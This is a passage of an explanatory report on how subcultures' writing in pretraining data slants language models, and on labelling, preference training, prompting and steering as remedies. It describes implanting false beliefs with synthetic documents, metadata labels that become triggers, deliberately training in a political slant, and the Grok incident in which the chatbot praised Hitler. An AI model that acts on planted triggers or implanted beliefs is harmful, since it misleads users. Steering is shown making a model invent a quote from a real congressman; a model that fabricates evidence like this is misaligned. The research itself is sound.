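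Later training can also reverse what a model has learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns trading ships to routes, and wrote documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness instead of maximising profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with over 100 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of these documents. They then finetuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the ship that fit the charter was also the most profitable. In new cases where the charter and profit conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

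Baines and colleagues then repeated the finetuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which profit took priority. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, but when asked about the charter, the model still described and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who checked the effect of counter-documents by asking for the model's opinion would have missed the change in its behavior.

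The documents also had a limited effect on rules that later training left out. In another experiment, the finetuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. A smaller model complied 37% of the time with them and 26% without. The gains were smaller when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. If counter-documents behave the same way, an essay that works through a particular divorce without assuming hypergamy should be more useful than one that criticises the theory in general terms.

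### How much text does it take?

Slocum and colleagues measured how much training text it takes to implant a single false claim in a model. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. Implanting a claim typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and the least plausible claims needed more.

Five million tokens would be 0.001% of a 500-billion-token corpus, a fifth of the estimated share of a web crawl that comes from the manosphere's main forums. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment's training text was half these documents and half ordinary web pages. This training also came last, after the model had become an assistant, and each set of documents reinforced one claim without any opposing documents.

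A model can fail to learn facts that make up too small a share of its training data, even when it sees them thousands of times. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained small models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested how many of the biographical facts the models could recall. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% or less of the mixture, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times.

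Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. To minimise the total loss, training should spend the next unit of capacity on a source with weight w only if

w × (loss saved on that source) > (1 − w) × (loss saved on everything else)

Below the threshold share, a model learns almost nothing from a source, however long training continues, because using its capacity on other text improves its predictions more. Larger models have a lower threshold because they have already learned the most useful patterns in the other text. Halving a source's share might therefore change nothing if the share is far above the model's threshold, but remove nearly everything learned from the source if it is just above. Because the threshold depends on model size, a reweighting scheme tested on a small model may fail on a large one.

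The thresholds of 30% or 40% don't apply directly to a subculture. Hundreds of thousands of unrelated birthdays and employers take a lot of capacity to store, and each helps predict only a few sentences. A theory such as hypergamy is a single idea that helps predict thousands of posts, so a model should learn it at a far lower share of the data. By this reasoning, downweighting a forum would make a model forget facts about individual members long before it forgot the theory of hypergamy.

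### Repetition and agreement

Slocum and colleagues also studied which features of documents make a model believe a claim. They began with documents that were vague, contradicted the claim in places and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude revise them with different aims. Making the documents consistent with the claim, or having them state it more directly, strengthened the model's belief substantially. Making them more realistic had much less effect. Whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent made no difference.

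If that holds for pretraining, a claim loses little influence by coming from an unknown blogger. A community whose members agree could then have more influence than its size suggests. Varying the settings in which a claim appears also helps. With the number of documents fixed at 40,000, using more kinds of document hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim in related tasks. Manosphere forums combine agreement with varied settings when they use the same account of women's motives to explain a break-up, a custody ruling and a quarrel at work. However, Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual claims, and agreement might matter less for values.

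Experiments on arithmetic and algebra also suggest that consistent errors are harder to counteract than random ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on problems that each appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer 59% of the total probability it assigned to the right answer and all the possible wrong ones. When the errors all followed one false rule, the figure was 49%, so the model showed no preference for the right answer. The difference is modest, and smaller models showed no preference for the right answer even when the errors were random. A different kind of false rule did slightly worse than the right answer.

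Krestnikov also points out that an answer can be the most likely one just because the others split the remaining probability. This could happen with Mass attendance. Suppose the 66% of pages with an explanation other than the reformed rite are divided equally among four causes, such as prosperity and television. Each of these then has 16.5%, so the rite is the most likely single answer at 34%, even though most pages give a different cause. Halving the traditionalists' weight still leaves the rite ahead, with 28% against 18% for each other cause. Deleting all their pages only produces a five-way tie at 20%.

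For every 100 existing pages, adding 18 that blame prosperity would put prosperity just ahead. But this would replace one disputed explanation with another. Pages that weighed all five causes would be fairer, but they would do less to stop the model from naming the rite first.

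## Can labels stop a model from adopting the views it reads?

Filtering and reweighting change how much of a community's writing a model trains on. Contextual tagging instead labels each document with its source, whose view it gives or how reliable it is. The aim is for a model trained on a labeled traditionalist essay to learn that traditionalists blame the reformed rite for empty churches, without adopting that view. Nobody seems to have tried this on traditionalist, manosphere or accelerationist writing. The closest experiments label news articles, toxic sentences and invented facts, and their results conflict.

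### From p(text) to p(text | label)

An ordinary model learns p(text), the probability of a document given nothing but its own earlier words. A model trained with labels learns p(text | label) instead, by minimising

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | label, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

The training loss is summed over the document's tokens but not the label's, a practice known as masking. The model therefore learns to use the label to predict the document without learning to generate labels itself.

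*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) illustrates the benefit of labels with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, a model has to infer the source from the text so far, and a few Reddit-like sentences can make it start writing like Reddit. A label identifies the source in advance. If a page is labeled as coming from an encyclopedia, the phrase "Novus Ordo" should be a much weaker sign of a traditionalist author.

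In the earlier Mass attendance example, a model that learned the labels perfectly would blame the reformed rite 90% of the time under a traditionalist label and 20% of the time under any other, instead of 34% of the time in every case.

Users don't normally label their questions, so the model's answers depend on what unlabelled text it was trained on. If every training document had a label, the model was never trained on unlabelled text, and its behaviour is hard to predict. If the developer left a random tenth of the documents unlabelled, the model would learn the ordinary mix of views for unlabelled prompts and blame the rite 34% of the time, the same as with no labels. To get 20%, the developer would have to leave only other people's pages unlabelled, or put a neutral label in front of every conversation.

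Labelling mistakes weaken the effect. If a classifier misses a fifth of the traditionalists' pages, the model blames the rite in 23% of its neutral answers, the same as when a filter misses those pages. So tagging can at best match filtering's effect on neutral answers, but it lets the model keep its knowledge of the community. Wrongly flagging a page also does less harm with tagging than with filtering, because the page stays in the training data.

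The table gives an invented example for each community.

| Community | Label | Start of the document |
|---|---|---|
| Manosphere | Source: dating forum. Standpoint: red pill. Content: opinion. | "She didn't leave because you worked late. Women leave when someone better comes along." |
| Traditionalist Catholics | Source: personal blog. Standpoint: traditionalist Catholic. Content: opinion. | "The churches emptied because the new rite took the reverence out of worship." |
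| Accelerationists | Source: technology newsletter. Standpoint: effective accelerationist. Content: opinion. | "Every licence a regulator demands is an experiment that nobody will run." |

General-purpose labels may leave out the writer's standpoint, which matters most here. *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) labels each document by its source, its type of content and how long it is likely to stay valid. Its categories include personal blogs and opinion, but a traditionalist's blog post about the liturgy and a gardener's post about slugs could get the same label.

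A blog's web address may be specific enough as a label without any description of the blog's politics. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained labels speed up pretraining while coarse ones make no noticeable difference. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), replacing each web address with a random string worked just as well, so the labels helped by showing which documents belong together. But both findings are about how efficiently a model learns, not what opinions it expresses.

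### Do models make use of labels?

Korbak and colleagues described an early version of the method in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored each sentence or line of the training text for faults such as toxicity, then put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. When the finished model generated text, they gave it a "good" marker to start from. They left some training text unmarked because ordinary text seemed to be unfamiliar to a model trained only on marked sentences. According to Castillo and colleagues, the method reduced undesirable output without making the model worse at other tasks. But it works only for faults that a program can recognise.

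Li, Cai and Shen tested whether a label can change how often a model repeats common misconceptions. They continued pretraining a 1.6-billion-parameter model on labelled web pages, then scored it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. It scored 36.6% with no label in the prompt, 35.1% with a label for an opinion on 4chan and 40.4% with a label for an official FAQ. So the model had learned to associate some sources with more errors than others. Part of the gain from the FAQ label may come from the format, since an FAQ page resembles the test.

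The score without a label in the prompt is more relevant to ordinary users. A copy trained on the same pages without labels scored 35.2%, 1.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit appeared only when the prompt named a trustworthy source.

Labels may also make short, unlabelled prompts harder for a model to interpret. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that training with labels can impair a model's ability to infer the hidden type of a text from limited context. A plain question about divorce gives little context. A model trained with labels might therefore react less to a stray piece of jargon but also be worse at recognising what kind of answer the user wants.

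On disputed subjects, a model must keep several answers separate. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) studied a simpler case, in which the right answer depends on the country. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States but not in Australia, and a model trained on text about both may give the American answer to everyone. The researchers trained models from scratch on the same English-language news articles, labeling each article with its web address, country and continent for some models but not for others.

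The test used 1,700 questions, each with different correct answers in two countries. The prompt named the country for all the models compared here. A model passed if its preference moved towards the right answer for both countries. Labels in training raised the pass rate modestly, from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% for models with 3 billion. The larger size made far more difference than the labels. Because each answer was true in its own country, the test did not cover rival explanations of the same thing, such as those traditionalists and sociologists give for the same decline.

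A label also has to keep working after the model becomes an assistant. In Springer, Advani and colleagues' *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), each pretraining document follows a short description of its topic, type, events and characters. The model learns to write these descriptions as well as use them, so it can produce its own before answering. In symbols, with z for a description,

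p(answer | question) = Σ_z p(z | question) × p(answer | question, z)

During post-training, Springer and colleagues masked the descriptions so that the model could learn how to write a good answer while preserving the range of things it wrote about. It lost up to six times less variety than an ordinarily trained model.

Encouragingly, this shows that descriptions learned in pretraining can still guide a finished assistant, but it would not by itself remove a slant. If the descriptions included standpoints, the assistant would sometimes choose the traditionalist one, perhaps about as often as would be expected from the pretraining data. The developer would also have to train the assistant's choice of standpoint.

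### Tying a belief to a label

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* provides the closest test of whether a label can stop a model from adopting a claim. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about up to 10,000 false facts. Each document followed a masked block of text that stated its fact. They then put a new false fact in the block and asked the model questions about it. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9% before training.

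The model gave up these beliefs more readily than beliefs implanted by ordinary synthetic document finetuning, both when challenged and when a question took the truth for granted. This suggests that a model may believe a claim tied to a label less firmly than the same claim without one.

However, all these questions concerned facts absent from the training documents, so they don't show whether, with an empty block, the model believed the false claims it had trained on. It is mildly reassuring that the model kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones such as Hogwarts, which ordinary synthetic document finetuning damages. But the researchers had also trained it on ordinary answers with an empty block or no block, which may have helped.

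When the fact was in the block, the model often presented it as its own knowledge and made up authorities to support it. The researchers wanted this, but it would be a problem for someone using labels to teach attribution. The model had learned to assert a claim when the label was present, which is different from learning that certain people make the claim. A labelled traditionalist essay might likewise teach a model to speak as a traditionalist under that label. To learn to say "traditionalists believe", the model may still need articles that describe traditionalists from the outside.

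### Warnings that models disregard

Slocum and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against relying on labels. Models believed the researchers' synthetic documents about equally whether the documents mentioned famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not have caused the drop.

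They then tried telling the model outright that the documents were false. One warning said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something untrue. A longer one also identified the false parts. Both reduced belief in egregious claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models still absorbed the documents' contents, even though they could easily recognise the warning when asked whether such a document was trustworthy.

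A meaningless prefix had a different effect. Slocum and colleagues put the same short marker before every synthetic document, masked it, and added an equal number of ordinary web pages without it. The trained models brought up the implanted claim less often in unrelated conversations, but mostly still treated it as true when a question involved it. Similarly, a label on manosphere posts might stop a model from mentioning hypergamy in a conversation about careers, but not from using the theory to explain why a couple divorced. A developer who counted only unprompted mentions would wrongly conclude that the label had kept the model from adopting the theory.

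One kind of framing did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents as conversations that began by telling the model that the facts were false but that it must pretend they were true. Once they removed this instruction, the model no longer believed the claims. A warning alone in a conversation affected belief only in egregious claims, and the instruction to pretend was less effective when it came before an ordinary document. The researchers suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role, leaving its usual character unchanged.

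This resembles the earlier finding that training on insecure code does much less damage when the training prompt asks for insecure code. It also suggests a stronger form of tagging, in which a developer could turn a traditionalist essay into the answer to a request such as "Explain the fall in Mass attendance as a traditionalist Catholic would." We don't know whether this works for opinions, or for more than a small part of a pretraining corpus.

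### Someone else's thoughts

A label that names the speaker also seems to give only partial protection. Wu and colleagues, who trained models on brief reactions to everyday events, also presented the same sentences as the reported thoughts of a person called Sam, as entries in the model's own record of its thoughts, and as examples on a therapy worksheet. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the models then chose the trained belief in kinds of response they had not been trained to give.

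| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Sam's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| The model's thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Worksheet examples | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Attributing the sentences to Sam preserved about three-quarters to four-fifths of the effect, and putting them in the worksheet preserved half to three-fifths. The first-person thought record had less effect than Sam's thoughts, so changing "I" to "he" can't be the most important factor. Wu and colleagues conclude that the sentences have the most influence when the model produces them as its own replies.

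Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam slightly more than those about themselves, and models trained on their own replies did the reverse, but the differences were only a few points. Their judgements about Jordan, a person who never appeared in training, changed by a similar amount. By analogy, adding "traditionalists think that" to an essay might weaken its influence on a model without limiting that influence to what the model says about traditionalists.

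### When should a label work?

In these two experiments, a model could apply what it learned to every context without predicting any of its training text noticeably worse. The web pages that Slocum and colleagues added would rarely have mentioned the implanted claim, and each of Wu and colleagues' training sets in this comparison expressed a single belief.

Pretraining on a disputed subject is different because a model that gave the traditionalists' explanation of Mass attendance under every label would predict everyone else's pages badly, and training would correct it. This is an inference from the loss, not an experimental result, but it fits the evidence fairly well. Warnings worked best on claims that contradicted what the model already knew, and labels helped in *MAPLE*, where articles from different countries supported different answers.

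If this is right, labels should work best where people outside the community write about the same subject and disagree with the community. They would do little for a subject that the community has almost to itself, such as the details of hypergamy, because the model has no other text to learn from about where the theory stops applying. They would also do little against a premise that the community repeats and outsiders ignore.

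A model might also learn to trust some labels more than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a model on questions about them. Separate training examples defined each string, for instance "xyz" as Cleopatra. Definitions that began with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions that began with another never did. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn which was reliable only from the training data.

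The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with no questions attached, and it made more use of those with the reliable tag. The tag therefore changed how much the model learned from new text, which is what a developer would want from a label for unreliable sources. The effect was small, though it grew with model size. On one direct test, where the model had to name the person, it did better with definitions that carried a tag it had never seen before than with those that carried the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

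These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues. Krasheninnikov and colleagues made each tag either always reliable or always unreliable across thousands of closely related questions. A university's name in a web document is much less closely tied to whether a particular claim is true. Slocum and colleagues also used 40,000 documents for each claim, enough to hide a small difference in how much the model learned from each document.

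A model that learns to trust labels this way may not favour true claims. In the experiment, a tag was reliable if its definitions helped the model predict other text. Posts from a manosphere forum whose members all explain divorce through hypergamy also help a model predict other manosphere posts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread and consistent falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories, could look reliable. A model might then trust a community's label too much because the community's members agree with each other.

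### A label can become a switch

A label that keeps a worldview out of ordinary answers may still bring it out when the label appears. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (Jia and Wu, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be. Jia and Wu finetuned models on multiple-choice questions in which a note reading "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained without the notes chose it about 12% to 16% of the time.

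Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem, because the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly without notes. Two models told to ignore the notes still followed the misplaced note 97% and 100% of the time. Replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word produced the same dependence.

A standpoint label is a weaker clue than a note that marks the right answer. In another of Jia and Wu's experiments, models followed a misplaced note 95% of the time if such notes had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if they had been right half the time. The risk that a label will trigger a subculture's views should therefore depend on how well the label predicts what members write. A traditionalist label might be a strong trigger because traditionalists agree on so much, while a label that covered every kind of accelerationist would predict much less.

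Some users want a label that switches on a viewpoint, for instance a novelist who needs a convincing traditionalist priest. The danger is that someone may trigger it by accident. A user might paste in an article with its web address, or a chatbot might retrieve a page whose heading resembles a training label. The model could then adopt the page's assumptions in its own answer, even though it had passed every test that used questions without the label. Tests of a model trained with labels should therefore include neutral questions with the label present, and with the label attached to someone else's text.

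Developers could prevent users from controlling the labels. In some experiments, Korbak and colleagues blocked their models from producing labels, and a developer could also strip them from users' messages. Castillo and colleagues give labels a separate input that the conversation can't alter. Their 3-billion-parameter model resisted attempts to override these settings better than comparable open models did. But if no one chooses the settings, the model predicts them from the text so far, so a user's jargon could still influence them.

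### Who gets a label?

A developer who picks labels by hand must choose them before training starts. Castillo and colleagues point out that adding one later means repeating the training. A list made in 2021 would have lacked a label for effective accelerationism, which appeared in 2022. Castillo and colleagues' model instead uses 844 groups of features found automatically in text, but none of these groups is guaranteed to match a particular community.

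Choosing which communities to label is also a political decision. If a developer labelled manosphere forums and traditionalist blogs but not newspaper columns and charity websites, the model would learn the views in the columns as its default, although they are opinions too. Labelling every document with its web address avoids singling out any community, but the developer must still decide which addresses should guide the model's ordinary answers.

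Labelling a text's standpoint takes more judgement than labelling its address, and many writers would reject a label such as "manosphere". An automatic labeller may share the biases of the text it learned from, and Li, Cai and Shen warn that their labeller could misclassify writing by underrepresented groups. When they compared its labels with those of larger commercial models, average agreement was between about 76% and 83%, depending on the type of label. Agreement might well be lower on whether an essay is traditionalist or merely conservative.

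Reliability labels carry the greatest risk of unfairness, because communities say true things as well as false ones. The researchers who tied false facts to a prompt block also included some true ones, so that the block would not signal falsehood. A developer labelling traditionalist writing would need the same precaution. If the label appeared only on the community's most doubtful claims, the model might learn to treat everything under it as doubtful, including the accurate statement that Mass attendance fell.

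## Can later training correct the slant?

Filtering, reweighting and labelling change the pretraining data, so a developer who already has a base model can't use them without repeating expensive training. Post-training can still change how that model answers. In experiments, a few thousand examples were enough to move a chatbot's political answers in either direction, but the change may not extend to questions unlike the examples.

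### Training on better answers

The simplest correction is supervised finetuning on balanced answers. For example, the model might be trained to answer a question about why Mass attendance fell by saying that traditionalists blame the reformed rite, others point to prosperity or television, and the causes are disputed. This finetuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so it makes such answers more likely, but it doesn't show the model which answers to avoid.

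Preference training supplies one. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, each training item consists of a question x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The loss is

L = − log σ( β × [ log( p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x) ) − log( p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x) ) ] )

Here p is the model in training and p₀ is a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the copy, because with a larger β, a smaller change is enough to reach a given loss.

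Suppose y₊ is the balanced answer about Mass attendance and y₋ is "The churches emptied because the new rite took the reverence out of worship." At the start, p and p₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the balanced answer 20 times more likely and the slanted one 20 times less likely, the bracket comes to about 6, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.44.

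The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so it falls even if both answers become less likely, as long as the slanted one's probability drops further. The model also learns from any other difference between the answers, so if the balanced ones are always longer, it may learn to write longer answers.

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used DPO to create a slant, which gives an idea of how little data a correction might need. The data came from posts on Truth Social, whose audience is conservative, and on Democratic-leaning subreddits. A large Llama model picked out the partisan posts, turned each into an instruction and wrote two opposed answers to it. In one right-leaning pair, about how to find credible sources, the preferred answer recommends the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one recommends the *New York Times* and the BBC.

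Training on about 2,800 such pairs moved Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the right, and training on about 2,300 opposite pairs moved Llama 3 to the left. The measures were the Political Compass Test and GPT-4's ratings of answers to a few blunt questions, such as what the model thinks of Donald Trump. These measures reveal little about subtler slants.

Training on unstructured text, without instructions, produced the slant less efficiently. This fits Vetter and colleagues' finding that web documents had more effect on a chatbot once an AI had rewritten them as questions and answers. If this pattern holds generally, a few thousand well-made answers could outweigh a slant that came from ordinary blog posts.

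Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested whether a stance learned in training carries over to other languages and to freer writing. They built 20,000 examples from 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements in English-language party manifestos. Each example asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each statement appeared twice, with the order of the answer options reversed. The preferred response for left-trained models was to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones, and the reverse for right-trained models. Because left-wing and right-wing statements were equally common, a model couldn't succeed by agreeing with everything.

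The training shifted the stances of Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian by almost the same amount. The rightward shifts were much larger than the leftward ones, since both models had started on the left. But when Weeber and colleagues asked for opinionated summaries on subjects such as privatisation, almost all versions still leaned left, though the right-trained ones leaned less. Anyone who checked this training only with a questionnaire would probably overestimate its effect.

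Another approach is to teach a model each side's case and then combine them. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, used 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written for a voting-advice website. The prompt names a party and a political question. The preferred answer is a comment by a candidate of that party, and the rejected one is a comment on the same question by a candidate of another party. Their training method, ORPO, adds a penalty to the ordinary finetuning loss:

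L = L_finetuning + λ × [ − log σ( log( odds(y₊ | x) / odds(y₋ | x) ) ) ]

where odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)) and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Stammbach and colleagues scored how closely each model's answers resembled real candidates' comments, from 0 to 1.

| Model and method | Resemblance to real comments |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5, no examples | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, examples in the prompt | 0.49 |
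| Llama 3 8B, no training | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B, supervised finetuning | 0.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, ORPO | 0.64 |

Without examples, ChatGPT gave nearly the same progressive answer on school vouchers whichever party it was supposed to represent. For Llama 3, training that contrasted the parties' answers worked much better than imitation alone. People preferred the ORPO model's answers about 60% of the time, mainly because they were more accurate, though often slightly less nuanced. GPT-4o then wrote a single summary of the parties' answers.

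This method could suit a subculture, because it keeps the traditionalist case in the answer and attributes it to traditionalists. But the developer has to decide whose views to include and how much space to give each. The developer can take a list of parties from a parliament, but no similar list exists for explanations of why people stopped going to church.

### Correction by instruction

A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation. It changes the model's input but not its parameters, so a developer can add or remove it within minutes.

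*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting changed models' positions on some political issues but not on others. Grok-3-mini's positions were the most stable and Mistral-7B's the least. No prompting technique altered the models' stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. These fixed positions could come from pretraining data or deliberate post-training.

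An instruction can also do far more than its author intended. In June 2025 Elon Musk complained that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was repeating the established media. In early July, xAI's published instructions for the version that replies to posts on X included a direction not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction.

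In its apology a few days later, xAI blamed other instructions that were active for 16 hours after an update. They told Grok to speak bluntly, without fear of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said that these instructions led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts, and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

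None of these instructions mentioned Hitler. xAI attributed the extremism to the posts Grok was imitating. It is also possible, on the author-inference account, that an instruction describing a kind of speaker brings in other things such speakers tend to write. If so, telling a model to be "less feminist" to correct a slant could draw out the manosphere's premises along with the intended change. An instruction about the answer itself, such as to attribute disputed explanations to those who hold them, should carry less of this risk.

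### Steering internal activity

Steering, which made models less toxic in the 4chan experiment, could also work against a political slant if some direction in a model's internal activity corresponds to a political difference. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found such directions for American politics, with similar perspectives lying close together. Let h be the list of numbers that describes the activity at one layer, and w a direction of length 1 that separates right from left. A developer can then remove the political component or push along it:

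removal: h′ = h − (h · w) w

pushing: h′ = h + αw

Here h · w measures how far h lies along the direction, and α sets the strength and sign of the push.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in the internal activity of the finished chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 18 of 32, a random Republican tweet scored higher on it than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The model's activity therefore contains more partisan information than its answers show, though the two figures measure different things, since the first compares pairs of tweets and the second counts correct answers about single tweets.

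Tam then steered the model as it completed 150 sentence openings on contested issues. When steered right, it completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a nightmare for taxpayers", and when steered left, it praised universal coverage as fairer. Steering didn't always have the expected effect. On enlarging the Supreme Court, the model attacked the idea when steered left and argued that it would be constitutional when steered right.

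Steering also made the model invent evidence, even at the lowest strength tested. The "nightmare" completion attributes its claim to a real Republican congressman, Mo Brooks, and includes a specific tax increase, but Tam could find no source for the statement.

Removing the partisan component didn't reliably produce neutral text. The model described Bernie Sanders blandly, yet it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that the lean may be spread through the parameters, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what was removed. Steering against a subculture would also need a separate direction, since one learned from party tweets would hardly distinguish traditionalists from other conservative Catholics.

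### Does later training remove a slant or cover it?

Some researchers argue that pretraining sets a model's tendencies and that later training only hides them. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) provides the most direct political evidence. It compares how Llama 3.1 8B completed 84 sentence openings, some unrelated to politics, before and after post-training. The base model completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice. The finished chatbot described the Foundation and listed its positions. A developer would want the same change for traditionalism, with the model keeping the knowledge but attributing the opinions to traditionalists.

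Inside the model, the spread of scores along the partisan direction shrank from 1.75 to 0.40. Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into thousands of simpler features, and found five with recognisable partisan content. They were active on some openings in the base model and on none in the chatbot. Pushing the model's activity along one of these features made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the chatbot still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the model's output.

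"Cuts" may be too strong a word. The largest pushes along the two partisan features moved the partisan score by about 1.5 at most, while an equally strong push along the full direction moved it by 12. *The Amplifying Mirror* found that pushing along the full direction made the finished chatbot partisan, so post-training seems to have made the chatbot less sensitive to such pushes but not immune to them. Some of the internal narrowing may also have little to do with politics, because the chatbot used only 244 features across all 84 openings, compared with 706 for the base model, and its most prominent feature reflected a formal, list-like style.

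A model needs a partisan direction to describe either party fairly, and Tam could push the chatbot both ways, so finding that direction after post-training doesn't show that a slant survived. If weakening the post-training consistently moved the model's default answers toward one side, that would be evidence of a hidden slant.

The work of Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, bears on this more directly, although they tested film reviews, safety and general instructions, not ideology. They compare a model's training datasets to springs joined end to end. When further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

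size of dataset × change in fit ≈ constant

If pretraining used 100,000 times as much text as post-training, the model's fit to the post-training data should worsen about 100,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation uses simplifying assumptions about how text is distributed, so this ratio is a rough guide at best.

To test what they call resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during finetuning. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Training later versions on earlier versions' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two losses were also measured on different texts, so the earlier versions' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

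Their test of rebound is more persuasive. They trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. Models given more positive or safe examples began the second stage with higher scores for positivity or safety, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The fall was steep at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts for a model returning to its pretrained behaviour. Across models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the fall was steeper in the larger ones. It was also steeper in versions of a small model that had seen more pretraining text.

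If ideology behaves the same way, a correction could wear off when a customer finetunes the model for some other purpose. Graham and colleagues' results suggest this is a realistic worry, since finetuning on even balanced economics answers made GPT-4.1 respond more extremely to provocative prompts. But rebound would return a model to the mixture of views in its pretraining data, not to the views of one community. In the earlier example about Mass attendance, the model would blame the reformed rite 34% of the time.

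The opposing view is that post-training can itself create a slant. *PoliTune* did so deliberately with fewer than 3,000 training pairs. Bladon and Bent found that Qwen 2.5 acquired its preference for China only after post-training. Political text in post-training data also leans further left than political text in pretraining data.

Results for OLMo 3 suggest that ordinary post-training has less effect. Ceron and colleagues found that the correlation between the model's stances and those in its training data was 0.91 to 0.92 for the base model and rose only to 0.96 after supervised finetuning. On law and order, the preference-training data contained a much clearer stance than most of the other datasets, yet the model trained on it still had hardly any stance. However, these correlations don't measure how strong the stances are, and the results cover only one family of models.

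The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Post-training strongly influences what a chatbot says in ordinary use, while pretraining determines much of what can resurface under further training or steering. In the *Alignment Pretraining* study, documents that made up about 1% of the training text had an effect that partly survived post-training. A subculture's writing, at its natural share of the training text, would probably leave a much fainter slant in default answers, and ordinary post-training could easily outweigh that slant even if the developer wasn't trying to correct it.

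### What developers measure

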